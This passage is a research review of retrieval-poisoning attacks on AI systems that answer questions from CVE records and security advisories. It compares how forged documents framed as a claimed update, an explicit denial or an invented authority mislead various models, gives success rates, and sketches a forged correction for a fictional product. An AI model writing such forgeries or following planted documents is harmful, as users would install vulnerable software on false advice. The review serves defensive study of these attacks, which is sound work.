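Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*. They asked three small models from 2024 to judge 192 vulnerabilities from before the models' cutoffs and 192 from after, on questions such as whether attackers were exploiting the flaw. The models tended to do better on the newer ones. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that outdated reports in the training data interfered with the models' judgements. If so, the models had remembered something about the older vulnerabilities,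 but not the current facts. The older vulnerabilities may also have been harder to judge because attackers had more time to start exploiting them.

In *CVE-Factory* (2026), where models had to repair vulnerable software, performance fell on CVEs published after a model's release. Qwen3-Coder needed an average of 10.3 steps to make its first successful edit on these CVEs, up from 6.4 on older ones. The paper attributes the drop mainly to unfamiliar software, and suggests that the models may not have memorised the exact patches. Familiarity with a program helps a model repair it, but isn't enough to identify which version contains the fix.

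A model may remember little about a CVE even when the CVE is known to have been in its training data. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) trained models further on vulnerable code and found that they did not perform consistently better on CVEs whose identifiers were in that training data. In the cases it verified, the data had included other functions from the same fix but not the vulnerable function used in the test. Similarly, for advisories, a model's training data may include an identifier many times in lists and scan results without ever including which versions the flaw affects.

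### Where there is a real conflict

Nobody appears to have published closed-book results on CVE facts for the leading models of 2026, or a comparison of how well models remember famous and obscure vulnerabilities. Older evidence is also sparse. *CTIConnect* (2025) notes that CTIBench, an earlier set of security tests, covered only a few models closed-book. Newer models may guess less often. In *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, a study of package upgrades by the software company Sonatype, the share of made-up recommendations fell from about one in four to one in 16 for the best model. Much of the improvement came from greater caution rather than better knowledge, and the study covered package versions, not CVEs.

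The usual definition of a knowledge conflict counts any closed-book answer that the provided text contradicts, even if the answer was a guess. ChatGPT wrote an advisory for each of the 100 real identifiers from GitHub. None was close to the true advisory, so the true records would have contradicted nearly all of them, but at most five showed any sign of knowledge. If ChatGPT had then accepted the true records, an experimenter would have recorded a very high context-following rate without learning how the model treats facts it knows.

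An experimenter could reduce the problem by asking each question several times and keeping only the vulnerabilities where the model gives the same product, score and fixed version each time. Consistency alone is not enough, because Gemma gave the same wrong VMware answer to two different prompts. Asking about invented identifiers as well would show how often a model repeats a guess.

Real conflicts are most likely for the few vulnerabilities that many people have written about, such as EternalBlue and the first Log4j flaw. Even for these, a model may recall the product and the kind of flaw better than the affected versions. For most other CVEs, and for any published after the training cutoff, it can probably only guess. What it learned about the software may still contradict a forged advisory that describes a feature the program doesn't have. But if the forgery changes only which version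 of an obscure plugin contains the fix, it probably contradicts nothing the model learned.

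## When a single planted document wins

Models remember little about most vulnerabilities, so a forged advisory competes mainly with the other documents in the prompt. An attacker who can plant only one document has to get it retrieved, and the model's answer must then follow that document rather than the true passages retrieved with it or anything the model learned in training. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* sets these two requirements for its attack, CorruptRAG. They resemble the retrieval and generation conditions in *PoisonedRAG*, but CorruptRAG's second requirement is harder to meet, because *PoisonedRAG* only required a planted text to work when the model read nothing else. Most of the evidence comes from general trivia questions. One small study used real CVEs, though not corrected advisories.

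### Getting into the prompt

The first requirement, getting the planted document retrieved, is usually the easier one. On the three question sets that Zou and colleagues used, the retriever put CorruptRAG's text among the top five passages for 98% to 100% of questions.

A persuasive text can still fail to be retrieved. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that supports a false answer with an invented endorsement from an institution. The endorsement alone reached the top five results for 99% of questions in HotpotQA but only 65% in Natural Questions. Adding material that covered everything the question asked about raised the Natural Questions figure to 94%, and the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o rose from 48% to 81%. If the longer text had been no more persuasive than the endorsement, better retrieval alone would have raised the ASR to about 69% (48 × 94/65), so roughly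 two thirds of the gain came from retrieval.

A planted document doesn't have to rank first to succeed. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a planted passage in each of the five positions in the prompt, and its success rate stayed between 93% and 95% on Mistral 7B and between 89% and 93% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Getting planted documents retrieved was harder on the one security collection where researchers measured it. *Semantic Chameleon* planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site. The system returned both documents in 38% of 50 attacks when it searched only by meaning, but never when it also matched keywords. An attacker who wrote for both kinds of search got the pair retrieved in 20% to 44% of trials on a smaller sample. A forged advisory would probably be retrieved more often, since the attack needs only one document.

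### Five persuasive strategies

Single-document attacks differ mainly in how they treat the true answer.

- **Bare assertion.** The document states the false answer as a fact and leaves out the true one. *PoisonedRAG* works this way when the attacker plants only one text.
- **Invented authority.** AuthChain attributes the false answer to a respected institution and gives the endorsement a recent date.
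- **Claimed update.** CorruptRAG presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer information.
- **Explicit denial.** DenialRAG, which Zhurekbay and colleagues published in August 2026, names the true answer, calls it a common mistake and explains how the mistake arose.
- **Invented history of change.** Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, acknowledge the old answer, describe fictitious events that overturned it, and cite several authorities for the new one.

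The last three use correction framing, which presents a claim as an update replacing an earlier, mistaken answer. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided mentioning the true answer, presumably because it might trigger the model's trained-in answer. Kortukov and colleagues had found some reason for that caution, since models kept their trained-in answer more often when the passage happened to mention it.

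Zhurekbay and colleagues found that a mention has the opposite effect when the passage also rejects the answer. They removed parts of the passage one at a time and tested each version on four models. Removing the denial lowered the ASR by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Keeping the correction but not naming the true answer lowered it by about 9 points, and cutting the correction to a single sentence of denial lowered it by only about 5.

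Kortukov and colleagues left open whether repeating the old value would weaken a well-written correction. On these four models, naming the old value and rejecting it made the new one more convincing, which helps forged corrections as much as genuine ones.

### The comparison on eight models

Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of the strategies. They took 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, planted one document per question, and gave each model the top five passages. They kept only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table shows their results averaged over the three question sets.

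| Model | Bare assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Explicit denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

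GPT-5.5 shows the largest gap between strategies. The claimed update succeeded on 76% of Natural Questions, 91% of HotpotQA and 69% of MS-MARCO, compared with 46%, 46% and 30% for bare assertion. Neither invented authority nor explicit denial did better than bare assertion on this model. GPT-5.5 was not among the four models in the ablation, so the 17.1-point effect of the denial may not apply to it.

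The absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. The CorruptRAG paper reports an ASR of 85% to 89% on GPT-4o, but Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 36% to 57% for the same attack on the same three question sets. AuthChain's rates on GPT-4o also fell, from 81% to 88% in the original paper to between 38% and 67%. One likely reason is that Zhurekbay and colleagues left out questions the system already got wrong, so the model always had some way to reach the true answer, either from the other passages or from memory. The comparison is therefore more useful for ranking the strategies than for predicting how often they would work in a real product.

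It came too early to include the invented history of change. Lu and colleagues tested that strategy themselves on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and reported an ASR of 61% to 91%, against 55% to 77% for the better version of CorruptRAG and 53% to 83% for AuthChain. But for Natural Questions they indexed only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages and added 100 planted ones. Almost half of the passages that the model read were therefore planted, although most of the planted texts had been written for other questions. The HotpotQA collection had only 200 genuine passages.

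The MS-MARCO collection was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages. The retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, but the ASR was 61% to 63%, so the model gave the false answer at least nine times in ten when a planted document reached the prompt. This suggests that small models are very easily misled by the invented history, but not that it works better than the other attacks. Its lead over the next best attack was 0 to 11 points, each result came from a single run, and the attacks were not necessarily tested on the same questions.

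### Why the best strategy differs by model

Zhurekbay and colleagues explain the pattern by what a model can check against its memory. An explicit denial might state that a television season had 24 episodes and that people who say 23 are wrong. A model can reject this if 23 is firmly in its memory. A claimed update instead presents 23 as the old accepted answer, since replaced by newer information. The model can't refute that from memory, because the supposed change may have come after its training ended.

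This would explain why better-informed models resist some strategies more than others. With explicit denial, the average ASR was 83.5% for the four cheaper models in the test and 53.2% for the four more capable ones. With the claimed update, it fell only from 76.5% to about 65%. The same explanation would also mean that a model that accounts for the possibility that its knowledge is out of date, which is normally desirable, is easier to fool with a false update.

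The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and it doesn't fit every model. On GPT-4o the claimed update did worse than the denial, and on DeepSeek V4 Flash the two were about equal. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all four strategies. It also followed instructions hidden in a planted document in 91% to 99% of cases, which suggests that it was unusually ready to follow any text in its prompt. GPT-5.5 followed them in only 53% to 57% of cases. Much of the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could therefore come from changes in how OpenAI trained them to treat retrieved text.

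A better test would compare facts that can change with facts that cannot. Lu and colleagues use the example of who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The cast of an old film doesn't change, so their false story has to involve newly discovered studio contracts, which could give a careful model reason to doubt it. Vendors often change a vulnerability's severity score or fixed version, so a false change to either needs no such story. If the plausibility of an update affects whether models accept it, the trivia results would understate the danger for vulnerability data.

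### One document alone and one among five

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.5 adopted a single false sentence 98% of the time when the prompt contained only that sentence and the question. In the comparison above, it gave the false answer in 30% to 46% of cases when the planted document made a bare assertion and appeared with four other passages. The studies used different questions and scoring, so the gap is only approximate.

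The obvious reason a single planted document would fail is that the other passages often contain the true answer. The model can copy that answer, and when several passages agree with each other and with the model's memory, the planted one looks like the exception. *One Shot Dominance* tested this on 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer closed-book. It changed the answer in genuine passages to a false one, made a second version with an invented endorsement, and mixed each version with true passages in different proportions.

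| Model | Version of the false passages | Half of the passages true | Two thirds true | Three quarters true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 38% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | With invented authority | 72% | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | With invented authority | 55% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | With invented authority | 56% | 44% | 46% |

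The plain false passages lost most of their effect as true ones were added, but those with an endorsement still succeeded more than 40% of the time when three quarters of the passages were true. The endorsement may not explain the whole difference. Replacing one name in a genuine passage can make it incoherent, as Xie and colleagues pointed out about earlier experiments, and the text that added the endorsement also restated the false claim clearly.

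The claimed update also holds up better than a bare assertion when passages supporting the true answer are added. In the CorruptRAG researchers' test on GPT-4o mini, adding such passages cut the attack success rate of the bare assertion from 69% to 14%, but cut that of the two versions of the claimed update only from 95–97% to about 80%. True passages contradict a bare assertion, but the model may read them as confirming a claimed update, because the update has already described such passages as outdated.

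Adding passages that don't state the true answer appears to have very little effect. Zhurekbay and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to 20, always including the planted one. The success rate of explicit denial went from 87% to 93% on Mistral 7B and from 86% to 83% on Llama 3.1 8B, so for these models a planted document on its own had almost no advantage over one among 20. Many of the extra passages were probably irrelevant. In a sample of 50 Natural Questions, the CorruptRAG researchers found that most had fewer than three passages supporting the true answer among the top five. Both models were also small and followed the planted passage almost every time, and GPT-5.5 might respond differently.

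Earlier conversation can lower the attack success rate (ASR), as a true passage can. When three rounds of related dialogue came before the question, AuthChain's ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%, and the ASR for bare assertion fell from 47–69% to 16–27%. *One Shot Dominance* suggests that the dialogue sometimes contained support for the right answer.

There may be few true documents about a new vulnerability to compete with a forged one. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about threat intelligence, meaning reports on hacking groups and their methods. For one of its five test questions, about the purpose of the group Scattered Spider, the retriever returned only planted documents. In that situation, a planted document has effectively no competition from true ones, however many passages the system retrieves.

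Retrieving more passages can also help an attacker who splits a false claim across several documents. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, divided one among five documents that each looked harmless alone. Retrieving more passages made it more likely that several of these would appear together.

### Answers that mention a false claim to reject it

Most of these success rates, like those of *PoisonedRAG*, count any response that contains the false answer as a success. Dahal and Xiong found that this inflates the rate on Llama 3 8B. They also checked responses to 20 HotpotQA questions by hand. For these questions, the false answer appeared only after they added a defence called TrustRAG. In 14 of the 20, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. A defence that encourages scepticism will produce more such responses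 than an unprotected system, so 14 in 20 is not a general error rate.

The problem could still distort the comparison between strategies, because a passage with correction framing contains both answers and may lead a model to discuss both. More capable models may be more likely to do so. GPT-5.5's 91% on HotpotQA is best read as an upper limit on how often the model accepted the claim as true.

The ranking probably isn't just a product of the scoring. When Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each response adopted the false answer, bare assertion still succeeded less often, at 22% to 46%, than invented authority (at least 53%) or the better version of the claimed update (at least 55%). But they tested only small models, and nobody appears to have rescored the GPT-5.5 results this way.

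### The nearest test on real CVEs

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave false documents about real vulnerabilities to AI security agents, models that use tools to find and exploit flaws. For each of 11 CVEs, they wrote one false account of how the flaw behaves, usually claiming that a protection in the software would stop an attack. They then checked whether the agent's plan depended on the false account.

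Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false accounts of three well-documented vulnerabilities, including the first Log4j flaw, but accepted seven of the eight false accounts of vulnerabilities published after its training cutoff. The exception was CVE-2025-49844, a flaw in the database program Redis. The model rejected that account based on its trained-in knowledge of Redis's scripting system, though an earlier model had accepted it.

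Park and colleagues explain these results by what the agent can use to check a claim. If the code or configuration shows whether the claim is true, the agent reliably rejects false ones. If it doesn't, but the model has enough trained-in knowledge of the subject, the outcome varies between models. If neither helps, the model adopts the claim. However, they assigned the CVEs to these categories partly by which claims the model had adopted, so the results don't independently confirm the scheme. The sample is also small, at eleven cases.

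Even so, the result for famous vulnerabilities is better than the trivia experiments with lone documents would suggest, which may be because of what the false text contradicted. Thousands of reports describe successful attacks through Log4j, so the claim that Java blocks them conflicts with much of what the model learned. A false claim about which version fixed a vulnerability conflicts with only one detail, which the model may remember poorly.

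No published study appears to have planted a false severity score, affected version range or fixed version among CVE records or advisories and measured how often a model repeats it. Nor does any study appear to have compared these persuasive strategies on a model newer than GPT-5.5. Attack papers from autumn 2026 still use older models. *InceptionRAG* tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) mainly used Llama 3.1 8B.

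### A forged correction for a fictional product

Suppose a company sells a message server called Quillmere. Its first advisory about a flaw gives 4.2.1 as the fixed version. Researchers then find that the fix was incomplete, and the company issues a correction naming 4.2.3. Later, an attacker plants a notice that changes the fixed version back to 4.2.1.

| Feature | Genuine correction | Forged correction |
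|---|---|---|
| Version it withdraws | 4.2.1 | 4.2.3 |
| Version it recommends | 4.2.3 | 4.2.1 |
| Reason for the change | The first fix was incomplete | The last notice contained an error |
| Stated source | Quillmere's security team | Quillmere's security team |
| Date | After the first advisory | After the genuine correction |

The forgery and the genuine correction both combine a claimed update, a denial and an appeal to authority. Apache's notice about CVE-2021-45046 had much the same form, so a filter that removed every document with these features would remove real corrections too.

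A language model asked to spot attacks may not do better. In the CorruptRAG experiments on Natural Questions, such a detector caught 95% of planted texts that contained an instruction, but only 10% of those that claimed an update. It also wrongly flagged 20% of harmless inputs.

If someone asks which version of Quillmere to install, the prompt would probably include both notices. It may also include the company's first advisory, which is genuine but recommends 4.2.1, as the forgery does. Two documents would then support the false answer and only one the true answer.

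If a model like GPT-5.5 treated this case as it treated the trivia questions, it would recommend 4.2.1 more often than not. Unlike the trivia questions, this case includes version numbers, and a cautious model might recommend 4.2.3 simply because later releases are usually safer. The text of the notices offers few other clues. The important difference between the notices is who published them, and the model can consider that only if the retrieval system records the publisher and includes it in the prompt.

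## Why out-of-date answers survive a corrected advisory

A user may get an outdated answer about a vulnerability even when nobody has planted a false document and the vendor has published a correction. There are three likely causes:

- Stubborn memory. The model has the correction in its prompt but still gives the answer it learned in training.
- A missed correction. The search fails to find the correction, so the model never sees it.
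- Old text beside the new. The search returns the correction along with an older document, and the model follows the older one.

The user sees the same wrong answer whether the search missed the correction or the model ignored it, but the remedies differ. Retraining a model to trust retrieved text won't help if the search misses the correction. The evidence, some of it from real CVE records, suggests that retrieval is more often the cause than the model's memory. Kortukov and colleagues found that models answering direct questions with real documents kept their old answer in only a few per cent of conflicts, though Bae and colleagues found far higher rates in programming exercises with invented notices.

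### How CRVA-TGRAG handles changed records

The most direct work on changed CVE records is CRVA-TGRAG (Conflict Resolution in Vulnerability Analysis via Teacher-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation), a system that Zhou and colleagues published in April 2026. They report at least 30,000 changed records, about 15% of the total, but don't say what counts as a change. A record can change just because someone adds a link to it, so the share with a new severity score or version range is probably lower.

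For their dataset, the researchers found 3,332 records from earlier years that had changed by the end of 2024 and kept the 1,060 with a severity rating of "high". Elsewhere the paper gives the dataset's size as 1,260 pairs, without explaining the difference. In CVSS, "high" covers scores from 7.0 to 8.9 and anything above that is "critical", so the filter leaves out flaws like the first Log4j vulnerability, which models are most likely to remember. A language model then compared the two versions of each record and recorded the old value, the new value and a summary of the change.

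The system itself has two stages.

1. Retrieval. The program splits the records where the meaning shifts sharply, so that the text about one CVE stays together as far as possible, and labels each document with its identifier. The search relies mainly on keywords, so that it favours the exact identifier.
2. Generation. A model that Zhou and colleagues have tuned to prefer new values writes the answer from the retrieved text.

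### Preference tuning towards the new value

The tuning method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Let x be a question about a CVE, y₁ the answer with the new value and y₀ the answer with the old one. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and P_ref(y|x) the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss for one pair is

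L = −log σ( β log[P(y₁|x) / P_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[P(y₀|x) / P_ref(y₀|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the new value and halves that of the old one. The expression in the outer brackets is then log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.39, its sigmoid is 0.8, and the loss falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

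The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so training can reduce the loss by making the old answer less likely without making the new one much more likely. A model tuned this way might stop giving an outdated score without learning the current one. Because the training always rewards the newer value, it may also make the model more likely to accept false updates.

### Where the improvement came from

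Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of the system, using scores from 0 to 1. Context recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports, and faithfulness is the same share for the model's answer. Answer correctness measures agreement with the reference answer.

| Set-up | Model | Context recall | Faithfulness | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
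| No retrieval, no tuning | Five models | – | – | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| No retrieval, tuned | Llama 3 8B | – | – | 0.26 |
| No retrieval, tuned | Mistral 8B | – | – | 0.24 |
| Plain retrieval | GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Improved retrieval, no tuning | GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Improved retrieval, tuned | Llama 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Improved retrieval, tuned | Mistral 8B | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

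Plain retrieval almost never found the right record, and its answers were no better than those of models given no documents. Improving the retrieval raised the correctness of the same model, GPT-4o mini, from 0.28 to 0.83. The tuned models then scored the same or 0.05 higher. So more than 90% of the total gain (0.55 of at most 0.60) came with finding the record.

Even the last 0.05 may not be due to tuning, because the table compares tuned Llama and Mistral models with an untuned GPT-4o mini. Zhou and colleagues did not test Llama or Mistral with the improved retrieval before tuning them. If these small models would have scored well below GPT-4o mini, tuning helped more than the table suggests. The paper describes no separate test set of CVEs, so the tuned models may have trained on the same records that the test asked about. Even so, they did slightly worse without retrieval than the untuned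 ones, so tuning does not seem to have taught them the corrected facts.

In the paper's text, correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and faithfulness from 0.36 to 0.88, but the paper's table has the two measures the other way round. The starting points also come from different set-ups, since 0.36 is the best result without retrieval and 0.49 is the result for improved retrieval without tuning. Compared with plain retrieval, faithfulness rose only from 0.70 to 0.76. Plain retrieval could score so high on faithfulness because an answer can agree closely with the wrong record.

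None of the scores measures how often a model gave the old value, which is the main limitation. A correctness of 0.28 could reflect outdated answers, invented ones or refusals. Refusals seem likely for plain retrieval, since its answers scored only 0.01 for relevance to the question. Correctness also reached 0.83 even though the retrieved text supported less than half of the claims in the reference answers, so at least one of these scores may be unreliable. The results are good evidence that failing to retrieve a record can ruin answers about changed CVEs, but they don't show how often a model still gives the old value when the new one has been retrieved.

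### Corrections that lack the identifier

Matching identifiers works when the corrected document contains the identifier, as a CVE record does, but release notes may omit it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) paired 159 real vulnerability disclosures with the vendors' release notes and found that none of the notes contained the matching CVE identifier. The collection also included 2,000 synthetic disclosures as distractors.

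Search by meaning succeeded for 13% of the questions with a small embedding model, but for only 7% with one about 15 times as large. The larger model was better at matching a question about a CVE to documents about CVEs, so it ranked the release notes lower. Only a structured index organised by entity, such as a software product, solved this problem.

Adding keyword search would not have helped much here. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* combines search by meaning with keywords and patterns for cybersecurity terms, but a pattern for CVE identifiers cannot match a document that has none. A system like this could find the original disclosure but miss the release that replaced its fix, so the model could follow its documents faithfully and still recommend the older version.

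Sometimes the database itself is out of date. The NVD adds its own analysis to CVE records, such as severity scores and machine-readable lists of affected products. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, under rules from April 2026, the NVD reanalyses a changed record only if the change "materially impacts" that added data, although users can request reanalysis by email. NIST is also moving the records it marked as deferred in 2025 into a category called "Modified After Enrichment". An operator could treat that label as a warning that the NVD's analysis may be older than the description beside it.

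### Old text retrieved beside the new

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how outdated text affects a model's answers. The researchers compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then had a language model write questions about them. Each question had a current passage and an outdated one. They tested three models on 10,000 questions. The prompt included the current date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prioritize the most recent information.

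| Model | Current passage and two irrelevant ones: correct | Wrong | With an outdated passage added: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave an "I don't know" response. A single outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though the prompt gave the date of every passage. Irrelevant passages had little effect by comparison.

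These results also help to separate errors caused by outdated passages from errors caused by trained-in knowledge. The Llama models' training data ended in December 2023, before the facts changed, so any answer they had learned was the old one. Yet they answered wrongly only 4% or 5% of the time when the outdated passage was absent. However, Ouyang and colleagues did not test the models without retrieved passages, so many of the questions may have been about facts the models had never learned. The error rate could be higher on questions where the models had learned the old answer.

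Sorting the passages by date does not reliably prevent outdated answers, because the order that helps one model can hurt another. When the prompt held only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time with the current passage first and 75% with it last. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%.

When the search favoured recent documents, it returned less outdated text but also missed the current document more than twice as often. Without any preference for recency, the search put a current document among the top five for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. With the preference, those figures fell to 70% and 50%.

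Newer models may cope better. *ContextNest* (2026), a paper from a company that sells document-management software, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 questions about invented company documents, each with an archived version that contradicted the current one. The model answered 28 questions correctly with the archive left in the search index. In one failure, the search returned only the archived version of a programming standard, and the model confidently gave the superseded answer. In the other, the search returned no relevant document, and the model said that the answer was missing. Memory cannot explain either failure because the documents were invented. But the test is small, and the paper does not report how often old and new versions reached the prompt together.

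Filtering strictly by version seems to work better than preferring recent text. For *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) wrote 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. Search by meaning barely distinguished between versions. For a question about a parameter in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, it ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because version 2.0 lacked the parameter and the later pages described it. Organising the documents by version and searching only within the right one raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. A simple filter on version labels did almost as well as a graph of versions (85.5% against 86.1%).

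The same filter would need some changes for advisories. The questions in that study usually named a version, but someone who asks for the CVSS score of CVE-2021-45046 wants the latest revision without saying so. The program would have to use the latest revision by default and know which documents are revisions of one another. Dates alone are not enough to tell software versions apart because, as Stuhlmann and colleagues point out, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

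A correction that ranks first in the search results may not be enough when the answer also depends on a second document. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), the search always ranked the correct update first, but on questions that required two linked facts, Llama 3.1 8B still scored at least 64 points lower than when it read the whole current text. The model's limited reasoning ability may have contributed, according to the paper. "Is my server affected?" often requires two linked facts as well: the corrected version range and the library version in the server's software.

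### Outdated evidence in threat-intelligence tasks

Meng, Tang and colleagues tested 15 models on tasks such as identifying attackers and recommending patches in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (September 2025, since revised). They sorted the failures into 15 types. One type, "temporal contradiction between outdated and recent evidence", affected 17.53% of cases for general models such as GPT-5 and 9.66% for models specialised in security, which the paper calls agents.

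The paper gives the entire dataset as the denominator, so these figures should be shares of all cases, not of failures. The totals for the three main categories support this reading, since they add up to 90% for general models and 69% for agents. If the figures were shares of failures, and every failure belonged to at least one of these categories, they would add up to at least 100%.

The labels are a bigger problem. Meng and colleagues first scored each response by its similarity to a reference answer and had people inspect samples to decide which scores counted as failures. Four language models then classified each failure by type, and did so again after being given one another's answers. People settled the cases where the models' answers differed or changed, which were fewer than 1.8% of the total. The resulting distribution was close to that of human annotators. The method classified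 13.86% of cases as temporal contradiction, and the annotators classified 13.98% that way.

The temporal contradiction category matches human totals, but its 17.53% includes errors other than stale answers and misses some stale answers. The detailed instructions define the category as getting the timing of events wrong, such as dating the first exploitation to 2022 when the advisory gives June 2024. Some stale answers fall under other categories. Repeating a vendor's claim after the vendor has corrected it counts as "skewed source", and insisting on an early account of an attack after later reports have replaced it counts as "conflicting reports".

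The researchers also tried to confirm the causes of failure by changing details that should not affect the answer, such as dates and industries, and checking whether the model's answer stayed the same. They then combined the answers across the altered versions, giving less weight to uncertain ones. GPT-5's score for recommending patches rose from 0.702 to 0.740, and its score for identifying affected systems rose from 0.822 to 0.853. These gains are weak evidence about corrected advisories, where the date often distinguishes the current value from the old one and a good answer should sometimes change with it.

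A separate experiment, which tested two remedies, is more informative. The first changed retrieval to favour recent and corroborated sources and present the evidence in chronological order with dates. For general models, this cut temporal contradictions from 17.53% to 4.25%. The second, instructions on how to reason about conflicting claims, cut them only to 10.45%, and the two together cut them to 2.55%. This suggests that most of the errors came from how documents were selected and presented. But the prompt had told the models to use only the supplied material, which would already have discouraged them from answering from memory.

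### How to diagnose a stale answer

Suppose an assistant's answer gives the CVSS score of CVE-2021-45046 as 3.7, the value that Apache replaced with 9.0. The assistant's operator can use three checks to look for the cause.

1. Ask the same question several times with nothing retrieved. If the model does not answer 3.7, memory is unlikely to be the source.
2. Read the prompt that the model received and look for the corrected score. Finding the right identifier is not enough, because an outdated copy of the advisory has the same one.
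3. Look for 3.7 in that prompt, whether in an older document or in the correction itself.

| Closed-book answer | 9.0 in the prompt | 3.7 in the prompt | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | No | No | The search missed the correction, and the model fell back on memory |
| Any | No | Yes | The search found only outdated text |
| Not 3.7 | Yes | Yes | The model followed the old text beside the new |
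| 3.7 | Yes | No | Stubborn memory |
| 3.7 | Yes | Yes | Either memory or the old text |

In the last case, the operator can remove the old text and ask again. If the answer changes to 9.0, the old text was at least part of the cause. If it stays at 3.7, memory is the better explanation. Each version of the prompt needs several runs, because a model may change its answer by chance.

### What a clean test of stubborn memory would need

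No published study appears to have isolated, on CVE data, a model's tendency to keep a memorized answer despite a corrected advisory. A clean test would start with records whose score or fixed version changed after the model's training cutoff, so the model could have learned only the old value. The experimenter would keep only the records for which the model consistently gave the old value without any retrieved text.

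The model would then see only the corrected record, with every mention of the old value removed. A second version of the prompt would restore the old value, to measure how mentioning it in a correction affects the model's answer. The experimenter would also need a comparison group of records for which the model had no stable answer, because some wrong answers come from misreading. Old, new and other values would have to be counted separately, which is not possible with the similarity scores in CRVA-TGRAG.

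The hardest part may be finding enough conflicts. If a model never gives the old value in n independent conflicts, the true rate at which it does so is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 300 conflicts. If a model remembers at most 5% of CVEs, as Abdullah and colleagues' results for ChatGPT suggest, finding 300 changed records that it remembers would mean screening at least 6,000. Current models may remember more. Choosing well-known vulnerabilities would also shorten the search, but the result would then apply mainly to them.

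## Blocking planted corrections without losing real ones

A defence that relies on what the model already knows can stop some forged corrections, but it would also block Apache's real notice about CVE-2021-45046 if the model had learned the old score. Favouring anything that looks like an update would let the real notice through, but also forgeries.

Neither the model's memory nor retrieved text is reliable enough to be the default. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used Google Search to collect ten passages for each of about 1,000 questions, and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without them. The answers conflicted for 19.2% of the questions, and in those conflicts memory was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved text 52.6%. (These figures add up to 100%, so the researchers apparently left out conflicts in which both were wrong.) An operator who always sided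 with one source would have been wrong in about half of these conflicts, even though the retrieved errors came from ordinary web pages rather than attackers.

### How four of the defences work

*InstructRAG* (2024) gives a model the documents and correct answer for each training question and has it write a rationale explaining how the documents lead to the answer. These rationales serve as examples in the prompt or as data for further training. Other researchers have used the name for lighter versions. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe theirs as sceptical instructions added to the prompt, while *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that first breaks the documents into separate claims. A result reported for "InstructRAG" may therefore come from added prompt instructions rather than the original method.

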